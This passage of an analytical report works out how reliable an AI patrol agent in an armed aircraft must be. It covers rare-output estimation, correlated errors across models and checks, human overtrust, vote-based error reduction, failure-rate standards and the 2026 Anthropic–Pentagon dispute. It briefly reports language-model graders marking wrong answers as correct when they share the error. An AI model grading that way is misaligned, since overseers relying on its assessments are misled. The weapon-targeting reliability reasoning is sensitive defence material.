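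The method requires access to the model's internals and to the probability of every word it produces, so a buyer who can only send requests to a supplier's model can't use it. It also needs an unsafe version of the model that produces the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. The brute-force comparison used 10,000 samples per request, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

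Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Thorough testing of the patrol agent on one description of a radar contact might therefore be almost useless for predicting how it responds to a slightly different description.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated much lower probabilities, but with small models and artificial inputs. They estimated how often random inputs would make one specified word fragment the model's most likely output. These probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. To check the estimates, they found the true values by running the models about 4 billion times.

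One main approach, importance sampling, searched for inputs that produced the rare output. The other recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to them and calculated how often values from that distribution would produce the rare output. Both did better than simple sampling, and importance sampling generally did best, so testers can sometimes estimate a failure rate without seeing a natural failure. However, the rare output was one word fragment, which is much easier to define than a wrongful engagement and far simpler than a six-hour patrol.

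#### Forecasts from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would behave when it received far more requests than its developers had tested. They measured the probability that each request would produce an unwanted behaviour, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as the number of requests increased.

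Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, suggests that beyond a certain point the highest expected score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many requests as the tests. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk for 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all tests of the worst single request, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest ten, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

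These results are impressive for a difficult problem, but for an armed fleet of 100 aircraft flying daily, a factor of ten is the difference between one wrongful engagement every 27 years and one every 2.7 years. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that adversaries don't change their approach in response to the model. Its results depend heavily on which ten requests are the worst in the test. A weapon programme could use it to choose which decisions to investigate further, but not as proof that the agent meets its limit.

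### US defence test guidance

DoD Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, seems to be the Pentagon's main guidance on operational testing of systems that use AI or operate autonomously. Operational testing means testing a weapon under realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. A guidebook from early 2025 covers the tests that developers run while building an AI system. Neither appears to set a general failure rate or number of trials, so each programme has to work these out from its own requirements.

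The Congressional Research Service's primer on Directive 3000.09 describes a stricter rule for updates. If an autonomous weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the weapon must be tested and evaluated again to confirm that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. But a programme could satisfy this rule with a few hundred trials, which would detect only fairly common failures. The Pentagon also has fewer people to question such a test, because the Secretary of Defense cut the office that oversees operational testing to fewer than 50 staff in May 2025.

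A companion manual, 5000.102, covers how programmes check and approve simulations for use in operational tests. For the patrol agent, checking the simulator may matter more than the number of simulated flights. If the simulator gives every fishing boat an unrealistically clear radar signature, all 3 million simulated patrols will contain the same error. Programmes can look for such errors by flying a few hundred real patrols, running the same encounters in the simulator and comparing the agent's decisions.

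## Setting a requirement for an agent inside a weapon system

The limit of 5 wrongful engagements per billion decisions applies to the whole patrol aircraft, and the agent is only one part of it. If safeguards in other parts stop most of the agent's dangerous errors before the aircraft fires, the buyer can allow the agent many more than 5 such errors per billion decisions. The number depends mainly on how often the safeguards fail together, which is hard to measure and easy to misjudge.

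### Dividing a limit among the parts

Engineers build a fault tree by starting with the accident and working back to its causes. Where any one cause is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when these are small. Where several things must go wrong together, they multiply, provided the causes are independent. Suppose a wrongful engagement can result from an uncaught error by the agent or from a fault in the weapon's release circuit. An owner who reserves a tenth of the one-in-a-million limit for the circuit leaves nine in ten million for the agent's branch. (The calculations below ignore the circuit and give the agent's branch the whole limit.)

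*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. It notes that such analysis assumes engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance, which is doubtful for a language model. Some accidents also involve no broken part. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control. For example, an automatic check might pass doubtful cases because a person will review them, while the person approves them because they passed the check. Both work as designed, so a fault tree made of component failures would not show the problem.

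A reliability block diagram starts from success instead. Engineers draw the parts that a mission can't do without in series and multiply their reliabilities. They draw parts that can replace each other in parallel, so that the mission fails only if all of them do. Suppose the airframe and engine together last the whole patrol 98 percent of the time and the radio 97 percent. To meet the 90 percent mission requirement, the agent must complete 0.9 / (0.98 × 0.97), or about 95 percent, of its patrols. It can therefore make only about 3 errors in 10,000 decisions, down from about 5. With a second radio that fails independently of the first, completing 92 percent of patrols is enough.

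IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Intertek (2026), a testing company, gives these bands:

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
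| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

Rabanser and colleagues give one in 100,000 as the ceiling for SIL 4. That figure therefore seems to be per demand, and it is the strict end of the band.

A demand is an event that a safeguard has to respond to, such as a dangerous rise in pressure. The figures per demand suit safeguards that spend most of their time waiting. The hourly figures suit equipment in constant use, such as the fly-by-wire controls that Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives as an example. An agent that directs an aircraft belongs with the fly-by-wire controls, and the checks on its decisions are closer to safeguards that wait. For a waiting safeguard, the basic formula is

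rate of harm = rate of demands × probability of failure on demand

*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) applies this to a gas plant where one accident in 10,000 years is tolerable. When the pressure gets too high, an automatic system has to open a valve, and a mechanical backup fails about one time in 100. With two demands a year, the automatic system can fail at most once in 200 demands, which is safety integrity level (SIL) 2. With 20 demands a year, it can fail at most once in 2,000, which is SIL 3. An agent's mistakes are like these demands, so an agent that makes more of them needs more reliable checks.

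Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces official guidance on the standard, warns that the formula holds only if the safeguard is adequately independent of the equipment it protects. Otherwise engineers have to account for common-cause failures, in which one cause makes supposedly separate parts fail at once.

A benchmark can supply only some of the inputs that these methods need:

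| Method | Inputs | What a benchmark could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Every cause of the accident, its probability, and which causes are related | The agent's rate of dangerous errors, if testers score severity |
| Block diagram | Every part the mission needs, its reliability, and what can replace it | The agent's completion rate, if the tasks resemble the mission |
| SIL | Tolerable rate of harm, rate of demands, and the other safeguards | A check's miss rate, if testers give it the agent's real errors |

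The rest has to come from the design of the aircraft and from its operational profile.

### An agent with two checks

Suppose that an automatic check and a human reviewer examine every decision that could lead to an attack. The automatic check misses one bad decision in 100 and the reviewer misses one in 10. If they miss independently, one bad decision in 1,000 gets past both. The agent's allowance is the limit divided by that share:

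5 in a billion ÷ 1 in 1,000 = 5 in a million

An agent that makes 5 dangerous errors per million decisions makes about one dangerous error every 6,000 flight hours. That error rate is too high for even the lowest safety integrity level (SIL), yet the aircraft as a whole would meet its limit.

Now suppose that one agent error in 20 defeats both checks together, perhaps because a false radar echo looks exactly like a missile launcher. The share that gets through rises from 0.1 percent to just over 5 percent, and the allowance falls to about one in 10 million. Improving the automatic check then hardly helps:

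| Shared failures | Automatic check misses | Dangerous errors the agent may make |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 5 in 1 million |
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 50 in 1 million |
| 1 error in 20 | 1 in 100 | 0.098 in 1 million |
| 1 error in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.100 in 1 million |
| 1 error in 40 | 1 in 100 | 0.19 in 1 million |

Making a check ten times better raises the allowance tenfold if failures are independent. When one error in 20 defeats both checks, the same improvement raises the allowance by less than 2 percent, whereas halving those shared failures nearly doubles it.

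If one error in 20 defeats both checks, the automatic check misses about 6 percent of all the agent's errors, because it also misses one in 100 of the others. Testers could easily overlook this if they measured the check on artificial errors that they had planted. If they measured it on a representative sample of the agent's own errors and still found one miss in 100, both checks would fail together on at most one error in 100. The allowance would then be at least 5 in 10 million, however the failures are related. A buyer who trusts the measurement but doubts that the checks fail independently could reasonably use that figure.

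Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. By the zero-failure rule, 600,000 decisions without a dangerous error would support the agent's allowance of 5 in a million. Catching about 300 errors with none missed would support the automatic check's miss rate, and catching 29 with none missed would support the reviewer's.

If testers don't assume that the two checks fail independently, they must show that the checks together miss no more than one error in 1,000, which means testing them on about 3,000 dangerous errors. An agent that barely meets its allowance would need 600 million decisions to make that many errors, and the safeguards were supposed to make a test of that size unnecessary. Planting errors is faster, but the result is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones.

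### Programs that fail together

The three voting programs that Butler and Finelli discussed are an example of N-version programming, a method from 1978 in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will differ. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Each version had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor.

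Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification without discussing the project. Every version passed a test of 200 cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the cases.

Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. One version failed 323 times, and a version from the other university failed with it every time. If the two versions had failed independently, their failures would probably never have coincided.

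Some of the shared mistakes were surprisingly ordinary. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

Redundancy still reduced failures by a factor of roughly 19. By Knight and Leveson's counts, an average version failed about 700 times per million cases, while at least two versions in an average group of three failed on the same case about 37 times per million. If failures had been independent, the factor would have been more than 600. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

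The programs were short, most of the programmers were inexperienced, and a wrong intermediate result could count as a failure even when the launch decision was correct. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating facts about it. But the finding makes sense because, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains, hardware parts wear out independently, whereas design mistakes need not be independent.

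Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made this cheap. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Language models with the same wrong answers

Buying models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

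These percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong, so they can't go directly into the patrol calculation. They do show that a vote among models can easily produce a shared mistake. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Buying both could therefore have added almost no diversity.

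Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. An automatic check on the patrol aircraft would have the same weakness if it were just another language model.

The problem seems to persist in more recent models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

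*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. Some of those questions may have been faulty, and newer models can probably answer others, but no vote among those 37 models could have produced a right answer to any of them. For the patrol, a simple program that compares the contact's position and identification signal with a list of protected vessels is probably a better safeguard than a second language model. Giving the program its own sensor would make it better still, since two checks that use the same bad radar image can both be wrong.

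### Reviewers who accept bad advice

A miss rate of one in 10 for the human reviewer may be optimistic. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online played the part of a drone operator. Each participant saw eight images, marked as showing enemies or civilians, for 650 milliseconds each. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say from memory which it had been. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

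The robot told participants it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online.

These aren't miss rates, because some of the changes corrected mistakes. The participants weren't trained military reviewers, and Holbrook and colleagues made the task confusing on purpose. But a reviewer who accepted six in 10 of the agent's bad proposals would reduce the agent's allowance from 5 in a million to about 0.8 in a million, even if the automatic check stayed completely independent.

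Participants who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answer than those who didn't. Reviewers may therefore be most likely to defer on ambiguous contacts, which the agent is also most likely to get wrong. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* adds that a fighter pilot who has to choose quickly from an AI-generated list of targets might overlook a civilian aircraft on it.

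A good agent also makes it harder for the reviewer to stay alert, because there are so few errors to catch. At 5 dangerous errors per million decisions, one patrol in 1,000 contains an error. A reviewer who supervises one patrol a day would see an error about every three years.

One remedy is to have the reviewer judge the contact before seeing the agent's answer, and to allow an attack only if both call it hostile. Holbrook's participants answered first but could change their answers. If their first answers had been binding, the laboratory participants would have been wrong 28 percent of the time, instead of 46 percent after the robot disagreed. The reviewer should also see the radar picture itself, because someone who reads only the agent's description can't tell whether it is wrong.

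### One model in every aircraft

A fleet that runs one model can fail all at once even if its average failure rate is low. The earlier fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying one patrol a day, would average one wrongful engagement every 27 years if it just met the limit. If every failure came from something that affects all the aircraft on the same day, such as a bad update or a new type of fishing boat, the same average rate would mean 100 wrongful engagements in one day every 2,700 years. Governments might settle a single mistaken attack with an apology and compensation, but 100 in one day could start a war.

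A good record is also weaker evidence for such a fleet. In ten years, the 100 aircraft would fly 365,000 patrols, but if all of them succeed or fail together on any given day, the record contains only 3,650 independent trials. Ten years without a failure would support an upper limit of about one bad day in 1,200.

Shared faults also reduce the value of spares. In the earlier example, a second missile raised the chance of success from 85 to 98 percent, assuming the two failed independently. If two aircraft run the same agent and fail on the same missions, the second does not raise the chance of success.

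Putting different models in different aircraft would help less than it seems. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interviews. If 20 employers had picked at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have gotten no interviews, but with the language models about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, but the models' choices were clearly not independent.

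Using a single model across the fleet also has advantages, since the owner can test it once and, after finding a fault, fix it on every aircraft. A sensible compromise would be to install each update on a few aircraft first and to stop the whole fleet from attacking after one suspected wrongful engagement. The stop has to take effect within minutes, because many aircraft could repeat the error in a single afternoon, before a daily review caught it.

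### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that engineers can get very reliable behaviour from unreliable models. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9 percent of moves right would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

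Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, because these often came from faulty reasoning. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

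If the right answer has probability p on each attempt, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p at 99.9 percent and k at 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion steps. The number of votes needed at each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task of a million steps costs about 2,000 times as much as one of 1,000 steps, instead of 1,000 times. The million-step run needed more than three million model calls. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using one of the other proprietary models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more.

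On paper, the method would easily bring the patrol's agent within the limit on wrongful engagements, even if every error led to an attack. An agent that is wrong in 1 percent of decisions could vote repeatedly until one answer leads by five votes. If the formula held, it would then be wrong about once in 10 billion decisions, and each decision would take about five calls.

But the method works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. Suppose that in one decision out of 1,000, the radar picture is so misleading that the agent has only a 40 percent chance of being right. Voting raises the chance of error on those decisions from 60 to 88 percent. The overall error rate is then about 9 in 10,000, which is about eight million times the rate the formula gives.

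Even the puzzle had a few unusually difficult steps. One took 18 votes because several copies misread which end of a list was the top of a stack. Meyerson and colleagues print examples in which two wrong answers choose the same illegal move but describe the new position differently, so their votes were counted separately. If the descriptions had matched, the votes would have counted toward the same wrong answer.

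The puzzle also had a known strategy, a complete description of the position, and a correct answer for every move. Because the answers were known, Meyerson and colleagues could measure the model's error rate on sample moves before choosing how many votes to require. They got promising early results with agents that split up multiplication problems themselves, but a patrol is much less orderly. Nobody can list its decisions in advance, a contact's past behaviour may matter hours later, and a boat's true identity may remain unknown after the flight. Some parts of a patrol, such as fuel calculations, meet the conditions, but ordinary software already handles those well.

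A unanimous vote is safer than a majority vote for a decision to attack. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever two programs disagreed. The patrol aircraft could hold its fire unless the agent and every check agreed. Some missions that would otherwise have succeeded would then fail, and the rule doesn't suit intercepting an incoming missile, where holding fire may be more dangerous than firing.

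### Writing the requirement

Industrial standards already require more than a reliability figure. The table of contents of IEC 62061, a machinery safety standard, has separate entries for what a safety function does, how often it must act, and how reliable it must be. ABB, which makes industrial equipment, points out that showing a system meets its safety integrity level (SIL) also requires examining its architecture and development process. For example, the process-industry standard discussed by Lundteigen and colleagues requires a SIL 3 function to keep working after one hardware fault.

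A requirement for the patrol agent could follow the same pattern:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | Identify surface contacts and propose or withhold an attack |
| Harmful outcome | A proposal to attack a person or object that the aircraft should not attack |
| Limit and exposure unit | At most 5 per million decisions, with about 200 decisions per six-hour patrol |
| Conditions | A named sea area and traffic mix, including stated shares of fog and missing signals; a fixed version of the model, scaffold and sensors |
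| Confidence | 97.5 percent, with the number of trials fixed in advance |
| Safeguards assumed | The automatic check and reviewer together miss at most 1 in 1,000 of the agent's own dangerous errors, also with 97.5 percent confidence |

The owner would need separate requirements for mission success and for resistance to deliberate deception. The owner would also have to define "decision" precisely, because a contractor who counted every radar sweep as a decision could meet a limit on failures per decision with a much worse agent.

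The confidence levels are higher than the usual 95 percent because the safety claim depends on two limits. If testers support each limit with 97.5 percent confidence, they can guarantee 95 percent confidence that both hold, whereas 95 percent for each would guarantee only 90 percent.

The requirement gives one miss rate for the two checks together because separate rates could lead someone to assume that the checks fail independently. It should also state how long the reviewer has for each decision and how many aircraft one reviewer may supervise. If the owner later assigns the same reviewer six aircraft, the agent's allowance may no longer be safe, even though the agent hasn't changed.

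## What "reliable enough" is compared with

The patrol owner's limit of one wrongful engagement per million missions is invented. A real owner would have to defend the limit they chose. People who argue about whether AI is reliable enough for weapons often don't say what they are comparing AI with.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known public argument of this kind took place in February 2026. Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) wanted both restrictions removed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions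 with the Department of War*, 2026). He didn't oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might be critical for national defence. By his account, he offered to help the department make AI systems more reliable, but it did not accept.

The department argued mainly about who should decide. According to *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026), its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. He also said that the military did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, so the department was, at least in public, demanding permission for a use it said it did not want.

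Neither Amodei nor the department said in these statements what failure rate would be acceptable. Anthropic later told a court that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, so it may not have had a figure to give. Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a letter to the court. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* quotes their view that current systems can't "safely or reliably" handle fully autonomous lethal targeting.

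The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that one was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

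The government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), but the court doesn't seem to have decided by early December. The department planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

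The two sides also meant different things by "reliable". Amodei was worried about dangerous failures. The judges who ruled for the department accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable for military operations (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). That is a concern about mission reliability, because an agent that refuses an order has failed its mission even if nobody gets hurt. Anthropic answered in its appeal brief (Courthouse News, 2026) that it can't see or alter Claude once the department runs it on classified systems. But if Anthropic had already trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, Claude would keep refusing them without any further action from Anthropic.

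### Three standards

Whether the patrol agent is reliable enough depends on what the owner compares it with. Suppose it causes 5 wrongful engagements per million patrols, which is over the owner's limit of 1 per million. If human crews cause 20 on the same patrols, the agent causes a quarter as many as the people it would replace. But if an older drone that the navy already uses causes 2, the agent is worse than that drone.

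#### An absolute limit

Safety engineers usually argue for an absolute limit on dangerous failures, like those in the rules for fuzes and airliners. The contractor then knows in advance what the system must achieve, and a poor human record doesn't lower the standard.

The best objection to a strict limit is that it can lead to more deaths when the alternative is worse. In this example, if the owner rejects the agent and sends crews instead, there are 15 more wrongful engagements per million patrols. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the RAND report on test driving, and David Groves made this argument about self-driving cars in 2017. In most of their scenarios, allowing cars only 10 percent safer than human drivers saved more lives over time than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The argument is strong if people would otherwise do the same job, but it fails if the agent is used for patrols that nobody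 would have flown without it, because then there is no human error to avoid.

#### Parity with the crew

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that an armed robot only has to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, who can be frightened, angry or exhausted. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the judgment that professional troops show every day.

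Showing that an agent is as safe as a crew is hard when nobody knows the crew's failure rate. Suppose crews have caused two wrongful engagements in 100,000 patrols, or 20 per million. By the zero-failure rule, about 150,000 patrols without a wrongful engagement would show that the agent is no worse than that. But with only two events, the crews' long-run average could plausibly be from about 2.5 to 70 per million. An owner who wants to be confident that the agent is no worse than the crews has to use the low end, which requires about 1.2 million patrols. This is less testing than the absolute limit requires, but still far too much to do with real aircraft.

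#### Parity with accepted weapons

Some lawyers and officials prefer to compare autonomous weapons with weapons already in service. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in 2013 that autonomy would develop gradually out of existing weapons and that states should regulate it through existing law. In 2018 the US government told other states at talks in Geneva that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more accurate. It would be inconsistent for a state to ban an agent for being slightly less accurate than a homing missile while continuing to buy the missile.

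This standard is weak because militaries accepted many existing weapons for use in narrow conditions. The Phalanx gun can fire automatically at missiles approaching a warship, and few small, fast objects heading for a warship are civilian. Its record there would be little evidence that an agent could safely patrol among fishing boats. Accepting a weapon can also be a mistake. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them, so requiring an agent only to match a mine's record would set a very low standard.

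### How often people make mistakes

Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have estimated human error rates for decades, using methods known as human reliability analysis. One of these, HEART, which J. C. Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, starts with a typical error probability for each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Typical chance of error |
|---|---|
| Completely familiar and highly practised, with time to correct mistakes | 1 in 2,500 |
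| Routine and practised, done quickly, with little skill needed | 1 in 50 |
| Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 1 in 11 |
| Complex, needing good understanding and skill | 1 in 6 |
| Unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | more than 1 in 2 |

The analyst then adjusts the figure for bad conditions. A shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11 and a poor signal by up to 10. If the analyst judges that a condition applies only partly, the multiplier is

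(full multiplier − 1) × share that applies + 1

If a shortage of time has half its full effect on a routine task, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and the chance of error rises from 2 to 12 percent.

These figures are rough. In a validation study Barry Kirwan published in the 1990s, about 70 percent of estimates from HEART and two similar methods came within a factor of ten of the true error rate. And most of the evidence comes from control rooms, where nobody is trying to deceive the operator.

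Even so, the patrol requirement looks demanding when compared with the table's error rates. Only a person doing completely familiar work, with time to correct mistakes, would meet the mission target of about 5 errors in 10,000 decisions. Someone identifying boats quickly on a screen might be wrong once in 50 decisions. With the two checks from the earlier example, the agent was allowed 5 dangerous errors per million decisions. A person who is wrong once in 50 would match this only if at most one in 4,000 of their errors was dangerous. Crews may well stay within that limit, since most misidentified boats never come close to being attacked, but nobody seems to have measured the proportion.

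Friendly-fire statistics come from real wars but are even harder to convert into failure rates. For much of the twentieth century, military writers commonly put friendly fire at about 2 percent of casualties. In the 1991 Gulf War, it killed 35 of the roughly 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reviewed the older evidence in 1993 and concluded that 15 to 20 percent may have been normal in earlier wars. Armies had often failed to recognise or report such deaths. After the Gulf War, investigators had better evidence, including traces of depleted uranium that American shells left on the vehicles they hit.

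The friendly-fire share of casualties also depends on how many people the enemy kills. If Iraqi forces had killed five times as many Americans and American troops had made the same mistakes, the share would have fallen from 24 to 6 percent. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how often troops had the chance to fire on their own side, which armies don't record. The figures also leave out civilians.

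The human baseline is changing too, because crews now work with AI. The US military used Anthropic's models to support its operations in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. Tech Justice Law's *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW* (2026) describes a court brief in which human rights groups complained that the argument over full autonomy overlooked the danger semi-autonomous AI poses to civilians. If a crew's record includes mistakes that a model suggested, an agent could match that record partly by making the same mistakes.

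### The human-relative horizon

METR's tasks allow a more direct comparison, because METR also recorded how often people failed them. A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, proposes defining an agent's time horizon as the longest task at which it is at least as reliable as METR's human participants, instead of using a fixed success rate of 50 or 80 percent.

Another way to write METR's formula for the chance of success p, with the task time t in minutes, is

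ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

Here a determines success on very short tasks, and b is the slope. The human-relative horizon is where the agent's curve crosses the one for people:

log₂ t = (a_agent − a_human) / (b_agent − b_human)

On METR's fitted curve, people complete half of the tasks that take 98 minutes and 22 percent of those that take 16 hours. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon in the same data was 137 minutes, which is longer than people's. But its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, and people did better on tasks longer than about four and a half hours, which is therefore GPT-5's human-relative horizon.

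The post finds that this measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. Its author thinks the new measure is a better guide to when agents will match people, because people also complete fewer than half of very long tasks. Extending METR's human curve to month-long tasks gives a human success rate of about 3 percent.

The main objection is that METR's human baselines are weak. METR says that its participants weren't properly motivated to finish long tasks and were new to the projects. The crossing point is extremely sensitive to how well people do. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was 0.40, against 0.38 for people, so the denominator in the formula is almost zero and the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author warns against taking this figure literally. If better-motivated people could complete 50 percent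 of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, the same agent's human-relative horizon would be 36 minutes.

The forecasts are less sensitive to the assumed human success rate. A curve that lets growth accelerate without limit predicted that agents would overtake METR's participants at every task length by September 2026. Assuming that people complete 80 percent of 16-hour tasks moves that date only to April 2027. But the author acknowledges that the statistical evidence for this kind of curve depends heavily on which models the analysis includes. The doubling time of 1.9 months also predates the Opus 4.5 result.

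For the patrol, the short-task end of the human curve is a bigger problem. A curve through the two human points predicts that people fail about 7 or 8 percent of one-minute tasks. A navy would retrain a radar operator who got one contact in 13 wrong. METR's participants surely did better on tasks that short, and the curve misses this because long tasks largely determine its shape. An agent that beat the fitted human curve at one minute could still be much worse than a competent operator. A buyer who wants parity should time and score real operators on the same contacts the agent will see.

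### When equal rates aren't equal

An agent and a crew with the same failure rate per mission can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each causes 10 wrongful engagements per million patrols, but 2 of the crew's and 6 of the agent's hit civilians. Suppose also that the agent is so cheap that its owner flies five times as many patrols. In the time crews take to fly a million patrols and hit civilians twice, the agent flies five million and hits them 30 times. Parity per mission is therefore a poor standard for a weapon that makes missions cheap.

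People and machines also make different kinds of mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Stress doesn't affect software this way, but a model can make mistakes that would surprise a trained soldier.

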